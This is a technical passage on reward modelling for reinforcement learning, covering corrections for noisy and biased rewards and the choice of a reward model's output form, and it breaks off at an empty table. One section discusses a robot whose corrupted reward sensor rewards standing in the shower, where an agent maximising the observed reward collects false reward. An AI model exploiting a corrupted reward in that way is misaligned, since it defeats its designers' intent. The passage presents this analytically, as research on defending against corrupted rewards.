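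With a trained policy and reward model held fixed, using the model's rewards reduced the variance of the critic's targets by an average of 59.7% under Gaussian noise and 76.7% under uniform replacement. In Reacher, a simulated arm, the model's mean squared error was about 0.025 at every level of Gaussian noise, while the error of the raw readings was 0.01 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.16 at $\sigma = 0.4$. At the lowest noise level the raw readings were more accurate than the model, yet PPO reached −14.4 with the model and −17.3 without it. This suggests that a persistent error may harm training less than a smaller error that changes randomly at every step.

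Rewards were harder to recover when the noise replaced them with zero. The average gain stayed within about 5% of zero until 90% of the rewards were replaced, when it rose to 59%. Romoff and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble with such unbalanced data, since most of its training targets were zero.

Atari games gave some of the clearest results. In Breakout, Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.4$ in the observed rewards cut the underlying algorithm's score from 252 to 7, and the reward model raised it to 210. Each figure comes from three runs.

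Chen and colleagues later found much less benefit. They retested the method on the same robots while developing a reward model that predicts classes of reward, and concluded that it performed about as well as plain PPO on average. Most of their tests used noise that moves rewards between intervals and is generally biased, which breaks the method's main assumption. But the advantage was also small under Gaussian noise:

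| Noise | Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 2,123 | 2,621 | 2,222 | −4.9 |
| None | PPO with reward model | 2,689 | 2,736 | 2,237 | −5.5 |
| Gaussian, $\sigma$ from 1 to 2 | PPO | 2,699 | 2,736 | 2,049 | −10.1 |
| Gaussian, $\sigma$ from 1 to 2 | PPO with reward model | 2,709 | 2,872 | 2,084 | −17.0 |

The two sets of results differ mainly in how well plain PPO performed under noise. Its HalfCheetah score fell from 1,392 to −131 at $\sigma = 0.4$ in Romoff and colleagues' experiments, but stayed near 2,700 with much larger noise in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The teams used different PPO implementations, which may scale rewards differently, so the same $\sigma$ may not mean the same amount of noise. Chen and colleagues also trained for twice as many steps and collected about twice as much experience per update, which lets PPO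 average out more of the noise. They suggest that the drawbacks of learning the reward function sometimes outweigh the reduction in variance. It is therefore worth running the plain algorithm on the noisy rewards first, because a reward model may add little.

### Correcting biased noise

Many reward signals are wrong more often in one direction than the other. A program that checks whether a task succeeded may miss 20% of real successes and accept 10% of failures. The false-negative rate (FNR) is then 0.2 and the false-positive rate (FPR) is 0.1, and the confusion matrix is:

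| | Observed 0 | Observed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| True reward 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Averaging the readings gives 0.8 for a success and 0.1 for a failure. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replaced each reading with a *surrogate reward*, chosen so that its average equals the true reward. (They write $e_+$ for the FNR and $e_-$ for the FPR.) Let $x_1$ be the surrogate for an observed 1 and $x_0$ the surrogate for an observed 0. The two averages must come out right:

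$$0.8\,x_1 + 0.2\,x_0 = 1, \qquad 0.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_0 = 0.$$

The solution is $x_1 = 0.9/0.7 \approx 1.286$ and $x_0 = -0.1/0.7 \approx -0.143$. A true success now averages $0.8 \times 1.286 - 0.2 \times 0.143 = 1$, and a true failure averages $0.1 \times 1.286 - 0.9 \times 0.143 = 0$. For rewards of 0 and 1, the general formula is

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}}.$$

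With more than two reward levels, there is one equation per level. Let $\mathbf{R}$ be the vector of true levels, $\hat{\mathbf{R}}$ the vector of surrogates and $C$ the confusion matrix. The equations are then $C\hat{\mathbf{R}} = \mathbf{R}$, so $\hat{\mathbf{R}} = C^{-1}\mathbf{R}$ if $C$ is invertible. Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning, which learns action values directly, still converges to the optimal values when it uses these surrogates. For continuous rewards, they divided the range into intervals and treated each interval as a level.

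With two reward levels and constant error rates, the correction only shifts and stretches the reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) points out that this has no effect in GRPO, which standardises the rewards in each group. The shift also cancels in RLOO. The stretch still matters if the objective includes a drift penalty, because the noise has shrunk the difference in average reward between success and failure to 0.7 and so made the penalty relatively stronger. The shift matters when episodes vary in length, as does any constant added at every step.

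With three or more reward levels, noise can cause a worse problem by reversing their order. Suppose half of all true 2s are observed as 0, and 30% of true 1s are observed as 2. The average observed reward is then 1.0 for a true 2 and 1.3 for a true 1, so a reward model fitted to the observed rewards would score the worse outcome higher. If true 0s are always observed correctly, the equations give surrogates of 0, −0.286 and 4 for observed rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Averaged over the noise, these surrogates equal 0, 1 and 2 for true rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

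*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies the two-level correction to agents that operate a computer. A vision model judges whether the agent completed its task, and PPO trains the agent on the corrected judgments.

### The cost in variance

Dividing a reading by 0.7 divides its variance by $0.7^2 = 0.49$, so in the success-checking example the variance rises by a factor of about 2.04. The reading for a true success has variance $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, and its surrogate has variance 0.327. Averaging surrogates therefore takes about twice as many readings to reach the same precision as averaging the raw readings.

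The variance rises steeply as FPR + FNR approaches 1. If both rates are 0.45, the divisor is 0.1 and the variance grows a hundredfold. When the sum is exactly 1, an observed reward of 1 is equally likely after a success or a failure, so the observed rewards contain no information about the true reward and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is above 1, the observed rewards are informative again, but an observed reward of 1 is now more likely after a failure than after a success. The formula is still correct in this case if the designer knows the rates.

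Wang and colleagues' upper bound on the data that Q-learning needs grows in the same way, as $1/\det(C)^2$. With two reward levels, $\det(C) = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$. They also propose blending the surrogate reward with the raw observed reward, which lowers the variance but brings back some of the bias.

Fitting a reward model is another way to reduce the variance. The designer first corrects each observed reward, which removes the bias, and then fits $\hat r(s,a)$ to the corrected rewards with squared error, which averages out the extra variance.

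### Estimating the confusion matrix

Designers rarely know the error rates in advance. Wang and colleagues estimate them from repeated readings during training:

1. Store the observed rewards for each state and action.
2. Take the most common observed reward for each pair as its provisional true reward.
3. For each provisional level, count how often each observed level occurred, and use these shares as the entries of the matrix.
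4. Compute the surrogates from this matrix, and repeat as new readings arrive.

If one pair has produced eight 1s and two 0s, the vote gives a true reward of 1 and the two 0s count as false negatives.

The procedure requires the true reward to be the same every time the pair recurs. If a slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the sensor never fails, about eight in ten readings are 1. A constant reward of 1 read by a sensor with a 20% error rate gives the same distribution of readings, so no amount of data can separate the two cases.

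It also needs many readings per pair. With a single reading, the vote always agrees with that reading, so the estimated error rate is zero. With three readings per pair and a real error rate of 30% in both directions, only 21% of the readings disagree with the vote on average, because the vote is sometimes wrong, and the correction would be too weak.

In a continuous environment the same state may never recur, so Wang and colleagues grouped similar states. They used 80 groups for CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and 16,000 for Pendulum, where it keeps a pendulum upright. For Atari they treated 32 neighbouring frames as one state and kept observed rewards for only the latest 1,000 states. If the states in a group have different true rewards, the method treats those differences as noise.

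The basic version also uses one matrix for the whole environment. Wang and colleagues describe a variant with a separate matrix for each state, but this leaves fewer readings for estimating each one.

### Results on CartPole and Atari

In CartPole, every step earns a true reward of 1, and an episode ends when the pole falls or after 200 steps. Wang and colleagues changed some of the rewards to −1. They then compared three treatments: averaging the readings in the manner of Romoff and colleagues, correcting them with an estimated matrix, and doing both. These are the scores for DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network:

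| Rewards flipped | Mean observed reward | Averaging only | Correction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 181.9 | 200.0 | 199.3 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 182.7 | 186.7 | 188.4 |
| 70% | −0.4 | 15.6 | 189.3 | 195.9 |

The second column shows why averaging fails in the last row. When the mean observed reward is positive, keeping the pole up longer increases the total. At 70% noise, each extra step lowers the total by 0.4 on average, so the best policy for the averaged reward is to drop the pole as soon as possible. The correction restores the mean to 1. Averaging the corrected rewards also helped three of the other four algorithms at this noise level, though the gains were small and came from three runs each.

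The success of the estimated matrix at 70% noise is harder to explain. When most readings are wrong, the most common reading is the wrong one, so the vote would give −1 as the true reward. Recovering the true reward requires further knowledge, for example that the noise flips most rewards. This problem doesn't arise when the algorithm receives the true matrix, and in that test DQN scored 185.8, compared with 17.2 on uncorrected rewards.

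Wang and colleagues trained PPO with the same correction on five Atari games. With 10% noise, correcting with the estimated matrix raised the total score across the games by just over 80%, and correcting with the true matrix raised it by 70%. With 30% noise, the gains were 81% with the estimated matrix and 120% with the true one. The games' scoring scales differ widely, so Carnival and Phoenix dominate these totals. In Seaquest with 30% noise, correcting with the estimated matrix lowered the score from 409 to 262.

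Chen and colleagues' retests had more mixed results. They ran CartPole with 50 random seeds and flipped between 10% and 40% of the rewards, which keeps the mean observed reward positive. Averaging beat the correction at every noise level, even when the correction used the true matrix. At 20% noise, averaging scored 436, while the correction scored 364 with the estimated matrix and 382 with the true one. The noise had not changed which policy was best, so the correction added variance without fixing a serious problem.

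On simulated robots, Chen and colleagues applied the correction using the true matrix and again got uneven results. With ten reward intervals and half the rewards perturbed, it raised PPO's score in Hopper from 2,188 to 2,632 but lowered it in Walker2d from 1,464 to 884. One explanation they offer is that the surrogate depends only on the observed reward, not on the state or action, so it cannot average over similar situations. Another is that the method has a scaling factor that is hard to tune without the true reward, and they left it at 1 for these robots.

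### When the noise could be anything

All of these corrections assume something about the noise. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved that some assumption is unavoidable. A policy's *regret* is how much less true reward it collects than the best possible policy. If every true reward function and every corruption of it is possible, any algorithm's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst algorithm.

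The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image:

1. Take an environment with true rewards between 0 and 1 and some rule that turns them into observed rewards.
2. In the mirror image, replace each true reward $r$ with $1 - r$ and change the rule so that the observed rewards stay the same.
3. The algorithm receives identical observations in both environments, so it behaves identically.
4. The two true rewards at each step add up to 1. An algorithm that collects 90 in 100 steps of one environment collects only 10 in the other.

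Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot whose reward sensor gives the maximum reading whenever the robot stands in the shower, because water short-circuits the sensor. The reading is obviously false to a person, but the robot cannot rule out from the readings alone that the shower really is that good and that the reward for baking cakes is the corrupt one.

Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with the theorem because their assumptions exclude the mirror image. In the success-checking example, the mirror image swaps successes and failures, which gives it a false negative rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.8. A designer who knows that the two rates add up to less than 1 can reject it, since its total is 1.7. Majority voting similarly assumes that the most common reading is correct.

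The shower violates that assumption because its observed reward is wrong in the same way on every visit, so a vote over repeated visits confirms the error. Even tight limits on such corruption may not prevent high regret. Everitt and colleagues constructed environments in which at most two states had corrupt rewards, the agent could move anywhere, and most states had reasonably high true rewards. An agent that maximised the observed reward still had nearly the worst possible regret, as did an agent that treated the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. With 100 potentially corrupt states, both lost 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. The agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other observation can contradict a false one.

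Their remedy is to collect information about a state from elsewhere, for example from a person who evaluates a recording of the robot in the shower. If at most $q$ states give corrupt information, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ different states. With $q = 2$, observations from five different states are enough, because at least three must be correct and they form a majority.

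### Correcting feedback with a few clean labels

For language models, a small set of carefully checked labels can serve as the trusted source. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set to correct a much larger body of noisy ratings of single responses, such as likes. It lets the error rates differ from one response to the next, which a single confusion matrix cannot represent. For example, if a user asks to move a meeting to 10 am and the response moves it to 2 pm, almost everyone will mark it as bad, but raters will disagree more about whether a worried user needs practical advice or reassurance.

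CleanRM first trains a network to predict an FNR and an FPR for each prompt and response $x$. It uses these rates to convert every noisy label into an estimate of the true one, with the same formula as before:

$$\frac{\tilde r - \text{FPR}(x)}{1 - \text{FPR}(x) - \text{FNR}(x)}.$$

The noisy labels alone cannot determine these rates, so training compares the converted labels with the clean ones using *optimal transport*, which matches two sets of examples so that the total distance between matched examples is as small as possible. The distance between a noisy example and a clean one is larger if their labels differ or if a language model represents their texts differently. Training adjusts the predicted rates to reduce the total distance, which makes the converted labels agree with clean labels on similar responses. Pan and colleagues prove that the predicted rates converge to the true ones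 under fairly strong conditions, including that every response has both truly good and truly bad responses close to it.

In the next stage, the reward model trains on all the noisy labels with a corrected loss. Let $\ell_1$ be the ordinary loss if the true label is 1 and $\ell_0$ the loss if it is 0. With an FNR of 0.2 and an FPR of 0.1, the losses become

$$\text{observed 1:}\quad \frac{0.9\,\ell_1 - 0.2\,\ell_0}{0.7}, \qquad \text{observed 0:}\quad \frac{0.8\,\ell_0 - 0.1\,\ell_1}{0.7}.$$

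A response whose true label is 1 produces the left-hand loss 80% of the time and the right-hand loss 20% of the time. In the average, the $\ell_0$ terms cancel, leaving exactly $\ell_1$. This applies Wang and colleagues' idea to the loss instead of the reward, and it works for any loss function.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets of rated responses. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, at rates that depended on the predictions of a separate reward model. The table gives $R^2$ on clean test data, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average label:

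| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| TrainRef, the strongest of 20 earlier methods overall | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM had the highest $R^2$ on all three datasets, although its lead on UltraFeedback was small and several earlier methods had a lower mean absolute error. Using one error rate for every response removed most of the improvement. That version also forced the FNR and FPR to be equal, so the drop does not come only from ignoring differences between responses. On UltraFeedback, the gains levelled off at about 60% of the clean labels, or 3% of the training data. The main comparison does not include a reward model trained only on the clean 5%, which would have shown how much the noisy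 labels add to the clean ones.

The better reward models also led to safer policies. Pan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter language models with GRPO for 20 updates and tested them on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. For Qwen3-8B, the share of safe responses on the HarmBench test was 66.5% with the uncorrected reward model, 74.9% with TrainRef and 79.4% with CleanRM. The reward models ranked in the same order on the other two safety tests and with the other language model. The judge, a language model, counted refusals as safe, and every test prompt was a potentially harmful request, so these scores don't measure whether the policies also began to refuse harmless ones.

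The noise in these experiments was simulated, and real raters may make mistakes that are harder to predict from the text. The clean labels must be free of the errors they are meant to correct. If the experts who check them favour long answers as much as the ordinary raters do, CleanRM will treat that preference as part of the true reward. The method does not cover comparisons between two responses, which Pan and colleagues leave to future work.

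## Choosing the form of the model's output

Policy-gradient training needs one reward per action or response, but a reward model can output something other than a single number. It can give a mean and a variance, a probability for each of several reward levels, or a paragraph of criticism. The designer needs a rule, called the *readout*, that turns this output into the single inferred reward $\hat r$.

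Zero-mean noise in the reward does not bias the policy gradient, so if the goal is to maximise average reward, the model needs to output only the mean reward for each state and action. Outputting more than the mean can still help if it makes the mean easier to learn, or if the designer wants to reward something other than the average, such as an answer's rating among its harshest raters.

### A single number

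In the standard design, a linear layer on top of a language model outputs one number, and the loss is the squared error or the Bradley–Terry loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common extension that adds a margin $m$ to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$-\ln \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-) - m\big).$$

With $m = 1$, a pair whose scores differ by 1 has a loss of 0.693, the same as a tied pair without the margin. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart.

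If the reward model outputs a single number, that number can serve directly as the reward, and computing it takes only one pass through the network. But a single number can't distinguish an answer that every rater finds mediocre from one that half the raters love and half hate.

A continuous score also almost never gives two equally good answers exactly the same reward. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *oversensitivity*. In one of its examples, the prompt is "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

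GRPO can magnify small score differences because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Four equally good responses with scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 get advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, the same as if they had scored 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Viswanathan and colleagues apply their remedy to an existing reward model. They score each response four times, each time with a random 2% of the network's units switched off, to roughly estimate the score's uncertainty. They then group responses whose scores probably differ by less than a chosen threshold, and use each group's rank as the reward. On a test with several right answers per prompt, this made one reward model treat equally good answers as equal 78.5% of the time, up from 41.4%. But it also made the model score a right answer clearly above a wrong one less often, 82.6% of the time instead of 97.0%.

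They also trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with GRPO, using four reward models, two strengths of drift penalty and three tests. Grouped scores beat raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and raw scores never beat grouped scores by that much. One standard deviation is a lenient threshold with three runs per setting. In one comparison, the average fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because a run with grouped scores collapsed. This would have counted as a loss for grouped scores if the collapse had not also made the standard deviation very large.

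### A mean and a variance

A network with two outputs can predict a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $w$ for each state and action. If the observed rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, the negative log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

$$L = \frac{(\tilde r - \mu)^2}{2w^2} + \ln w.$$

The first term of the loss favours a large $w$ where the readings scatter widely, and the second keeps $w$ from growing everywhere. The gradient for the mean is $(\mu - \tilde r)/w^2$, so the same error has 16 times as much effect where $w = 0.5$ as where $w = 2$. Reliable readings therefore have the most influence on the fit. However, the network can also lower its loss by assigning a large $w$ to inputs that are merely hard to predict, and it then learns their means slowly.

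The reward is usually the Gaussian's mean, $\mu$. A designer can instead sample from the distribution, or subtract a multiple of $w$ from $\mu$ to penalise uncertainty. But a Gaussian has only one peak. If half the ratings are 0 and half are 4, the best fit peaks at 2, a rating that nobody gave.

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Reward Estimation for Effective Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used Gaussian outputs for teams of agents. In a team, an agent can take the same action in the same situation and receive different rewards, because its partners act differently. Their best version works as follows:

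1. Each agent has a reward model that outputs a Gaussian for every action available to it, including those it did not take.
2. The algorithm lists the observed reward for the action taken and the Gaussian means for the others.
3. It averages this list using the policy's action probabilities as weights. The result trains the critic.
4. The policy's advantages combine the critic's values with the raw observed reward.

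Suppose the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent takes the first and receives a reward of 2.0, and the reward model predicts mean rewards of 1.0 and 4.0 for the other two. The critic then trains on a reward of 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 4.0 = 2.1. The inferred rewards affect the policy only through the critic.

Hu and colleagues tested nine tasks with 2 to 10 agents, each under three kinds of reward. They rescaled the scores so that the worst method in each setting got 0 and the best got 10. Their method averaged 9.80. A version that predicts a single number, as Romoff and colleagues' model does, averaged 9.10, and MADDPG, an algorithm without a reward model, averaged 9.08.

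These results are weak evidence about the effect of the Gaussian itself. With exact rewards, the two reward models scored −3,070 and −3,101 on a navigation task with seven agents, a gap well within the margins of error. Adding a random amount to each reward, to imitate interaction between agents, widened the gap to 888 against −480. But this amount was centred on the action's index number with a spread of only 0.001, so it was almost a fixed bonus per action, and a Gaussian with so little variance is in effect a single number. The gain probably came from predicting and averaging over all the actions. The variance could affect training only through the loss, because the method used the means as its output.

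### Quantiles

Instead of assuming a shape, a network can output several quantiles of the reward. The quantile at level $q$ is the value that a share $q$ of the readings fall below. Each output $\hat r_q$ has its own loss:

$$L_q = \begin{cases} q\,(\tilde r - \hat r_q) & \text{if } \tilde r \ge \hat r_q \\ (1-q)\,(\hat r_q - \tilde r) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For $q = 0.1$, the quantile loss penalizes an output that is too high nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so the loss is lowest when 10% of readings lie below the output. The average of evenly spaced quantiles approximates the mean. A cautious designer can use a low quantile as the reward instead.

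Quantiles can describe distributions with several peaks and need no fixed range. But the loss doesn't force the predicted 10% quantile to stay below the predicted 20% quantile. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) lists such crossings as a weakness of quantile outputs, along with unstable estimates at the extremes.

### Probabilities over fixed bins

The network can also predict reward by classification. The designer fixes a set of reward values $b_1, \dots, b_m$, called bins, and the last layer outputs a probability $p_i$ for each. The predicted reward is usually the average $\hat r = \sum_i p_i b_i$, which can fall between bins. The loss is the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$, where $q_i$ are target probabilities computed from the observed reward.

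Suppose the bins are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the observed reward is 2.3. There are three common ways to encode it:

| Target | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Gaussian-smoothed | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 2.3 |

*One-hot* encoding puts all the probability on the nearest bin and loses the 0.3. *Two-hot* encoding splits it between the two neighbouring bins. The reward lies 0.3 of the way from 2 to 3, so bin 3 gets 0.3 and bin 2 gets 0.7, and the mean is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3. (The two-hot formula printed in Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, has these two weights swapped.)

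*Gaussian smoothing*, also known as HL-Gauss, centres a bell curve on the observed reward and gives each bin a probability equal to the area under the curve within that bin. The row above uses a standard deviation of 0.75 bin widths, which is Farebrother and colleagues' default. Ordinary cross-entropy ignores the order of the bins, but smoothing makes the targets reflect some of that order by giving bins near the observed reward more probability than distant ones. Another option is to use a loss that takes the order into account directly. The number of bins also affects accuracy.

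Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, used a two-hot reward model in DreamerV3, a program that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined experience. The policy never receives a real reward during this imagined practice, so the reward model supplies all of them. One configuration had to work for over 150 tasks with very different reward scales. Hafner and colleagues therefore spaced the bins exponentially, at

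$$b = \text{sign}(z)\,\big(e^{|z|} - 1\big), \qquad z \text{ from } -20 \text{ to } 20.$$

With one bin per whole number $z$, the first four positive bins are at 1.7, 6.4, 19.1 and 53.6, and the last is near 485 million. A reward of 10 lies 28% of the way from 6.4 to 19.1, so its two-hot weights are 0.72 on the bin at 6.4 and 0.28 on the bin at 19.1.

With bins spaced this widely, one extra percentage point of probability on the top bin would raise the predicted reward by about 4.9 million. Hafner and colleagues noticed that untrained networks could predict large rewards and delay learning, so they set the output layer's weights to zero at the start. Every bin then has the same probability, and the positive and negative bins cancel to give a predicted reward of 0.

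### Why cross-entropy can train more steadily

Suppose a network predicts a reward of $\hat r = 0$ and the observed reward is $\tilde r = 1{,}000$. With the loss $\tfrac12(\hat r - \tilde r)^2$, the gradient at the output is $\hat r - \tilde r = -1{,}000$. For an observed reward of 1, it would be −1. The same learning rate applies to both. If it is high enough to learn small rewards quickly, one large reward can change the weights far too much, and if it is low enough for large rewards, the network learns the small ones very slowly.

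With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to each bin's logit is $p_i - q_i$, the predicted probability minus the target probability. Each gradient lies between −1 and 1, and their absolute values sum to at most 2. The bin positions do not appear in the gradient, so multiplying every reward and every bin position by 1,000 leaves it unchanged.

Hafner and colleagues describe drawbacks to other ways of handling large rewards. Losses that grow less steeply than the squared error can make learning stall, and dividing the rewards by a running estimate of their scale makes the targets shift during training. When they removed techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, the two-hot output was among the three that mattered most on average. They removed it from the reward model and the critic together, so the reward model's share of the benefit is unknown.

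### Evidence from critics

Most of the evidence for bins comes from critics, which predict value rather than reward. Farebrother and colleagues found that Gaussian-smoothed targets improved value functions by about 30% on Atari games with one large network design and by 67% on robotic manipulation with another. They attribute the gains mainly to better handling of noisy and shifting targets.

*Start Classifying* (2026) tested the idea in PPO for language models. A checker gave each final answer a reward of 1 or 0, so there was no learned reward model. Only the critic's output and loss varied. These are the average success rates on five sets of competition mathematics problems, with 256 attempts per problem:

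| Critic's output and target | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| One number, squared error | 15.88 |
| Two classes, success or failure | 15.50 |
| Bins, one-hot | 14.86 |
| Bins, two-hot | 17.55 |
| Bins, Gaussian-smoothed | 18.74 |

The policy received only the mean of the critic's distribution, so any benefit came from a more accurate mean. With the squared-error critic, correct answers on one of the competitions had an average advantage of +0.23 and wrong answers −0.60, which suggests that the critic overestimated the chance of success. With the smoothed critic, the averages were about +0.46 and −0.46.

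The comparison between encodings probably applies to reward models too. Bins with one-hot targets did worse than plain squared error, so switching to classification is not enough if the encoding discards information. The argument about gradient size also applies, because it concerns the loss and not what the network predicts.

The gains may not be the same size for reward models. A loss that handles moving targets well should help a reward model less than a critic, because the true reward does not change with the policy. *Start Classifying* also used rewards that were already between 0 and 1, so its results don't show how much bins help when scales vary widely, which is where they should help most.

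Reward models trained on comparisons have much less need for bins, because a comparison provides no number to encode and the Bradley–Terry loss already has a bounded gradient. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score gap $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - 1$, which lies between −1 and 0. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes this loss as training a binary classifier. The remaining reason to use bins is to represent disagreement or uncertainty. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does this by using a language model's vocabulary to read a probability for each rating on an ordered scale, and combines it with training on pairs.

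### Several attributes

A reward model can also have one output per attribute, such as correctness, helpfulness and politeness. The loss is the squared error over only the attributes that the raters labelled, so a designer can combine datasets with different rating forms. ArmoRM, a reward model of this kind, was trained on 569,000 examples covering 19 attributes, with each example labelled for only some of them.

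The readout is usually a weighted sum of the scores, and the weights can change which answer ranks higher. Suppose answer A scores 4 for correctness and 1 for politeness, while answer B scores 2 and 4. With equal weights, B gets the higher reward, 3.0 to 2.5. With a weight of 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on politeness, A does, 3.1 to 2.6. A small network called a gate can also set the weights for each prompt.

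Scoring attributes separately lets the designer see why a response scored well and adjust each attribute's weight without retraining the rest of the network. But someone has to choose the attributes in advance, and a quality missing from the list has no direct effect on the reward. Each attribute's score is still a single number, so it doesn't show disagreement about that attribute.

### Samples from a diffusion head

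Wang, He and colleagues wanted an output that could take any shape, including several peaks. They borrowed *diffusion*, a method that image generators use to turn random noise into a picture, and applied it to a short list of ratings:

1. A language model with 7.5 billion parameters turns the prompt and response into one vector. Its weights stay fixed.
2. A small network with 12 million parameters, the diffusion head, starts from 19 random numbers, one per attribute.
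3. In ten steps, the head estimates the noise in these numbers and removes some of it. The result is one sample of the 19 ratings.
4. The program draws 32 samples in parallel and averages them, then averages across the attributes to get $\hat r$.

For training, the program mixes real ratings $r_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, r_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

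where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards 0 as the amount of noise grows. The head receives $r_t$, the noise level and the vector from step 1, and its loss is the squared error of its estimate of $\epsilon$. For comparisons, which have no ratings, Wang, He and colleagues gave the chosen response an artificial rating one point above that of the rejected response and added a Bradley–Terry loss.

The table gives average scores over six tests of how well a reward model picks the better response:

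| Reward model | Output | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 19 attributes | 62.3 |
| QRM, 8 billion parameters | Quantiles | 64.1 |
| FsfairX | One number | 64.3 |
| URM | Mean and variance | 66.1 |
| Diffusion, trained on ratings | Samples | 66.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | One number | 76.9 |

ArmoRM is the closest comparison, because it and the diffusion model were trained on the same data. FsfairX is also informative, because the diffusion model uses FsfairX's language model with the original output layer removed. The diffusion model leads FsfairX by 1.9 points on average, but most of that lead comes from one test, RMB, where it scored 78.0 and FsfairX scored 70.2. On the other five tests, its average lead is 0.8 points. Skywork-Reward-V2, which has an ordinary single output, leads by a large margin, which suggests that the training data and the underlying language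 model matter more than the form of the output.

Wang, He and colleagues used PPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of three reward models, and the diffusion model did slightly better than the other two. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the policy started at 59.4 and reached 71.5 with ArmoRM, 73.6 with FsfairX and 74.8 with the diffusion model. The reward was the mean of the diffusion model's output distribution, so the distribution's shape had no direct effect on training. They do not report repeated runs, so the 1.2-point lead over FsfairX could be due to chance.

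The model took 64 milliseconds to score a response, compared with 39 for FsfairX. Drawing more samples hardly affects the time, because they run in parallel, but it improves accuracy. On one test, the model scored 56.5 with a single sample and 65.6 with 32. A single sample adds noise to the reward that changes with each draw. Averaging over samples removes most of this noise, but not the persistent error in the head's distribution.

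### A written judgment

A *generative reward model* keeps the language model's ordinary last layer and writes its assessment as text. The text may include a long discussion of the response before the final score, which a program extracts as the reward. The basic loss is the usual next-token cross-entropy, computed on example judgments.

This loss suits numbers poorly. If the target is 100, the outputs 101 and 200 each get one digit wrong, so the loss may treat them as equally bad, although one is off by 1 and the other by 100. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), who give this example in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, instead applied reinforcement learning to the finished number, with the negative squared error as the reward. This made the written predictions more accurate than those of networks with a single output or with bins, though they tested it on tabular data and code metrics, not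 on reward modelling.

When a reward model writes its score as text, a designer can use one sampled score or combine several. The mean suits a squared-error criterion, and the median suits an absolute-error criterion.

Written judgments include reasons that a person can check, and a designer can change the criteria by editing the prompt. But generating them is much slower than one pass through a scalar model, which matters when training needs a score for every response. In Wang, He and colleagues' comparison, two models that write judgments, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-GRM-27B, averaged 67.7 and 65.6, well below the best scalar model. Both are old, so these scores are weak evidence of what current language models could do.

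Having a model write its judgment repeatedly does not necessarily reveal disagreement among people. Wang, He and colleagues collected 100 scores for one contested response. The written scores from DeepSeek-GRM-27B clustered around a single value, while the diffusion model's scores formed several separate groups. The written scores varied because of randomness in word choice, which need not match the variation among human raters.

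### Turning a distribution into one reward

Human ratings of a single response often have more than one peak. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, several people rated each response from 0 to 4. Wang, He and colleagues found that 24% of the responses received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. For such responses, the way the reward is computed from the model's output can determine what the policy learns.

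Suppose ten people rate a blunt answer to a personal question. Six of them give it a 4 and the other four give it a 0. The policy could also write a bland answer that everyone rates 2, or a careful one that everyone rates 3. The last two columns show the blunt answer's reward minus the alternative's. If the difference is positive, training makes the blunt answer more likely relative to that alternative.

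| Readout | Reward for the blunt answer | Compared with the bland answer | Compared with the careful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
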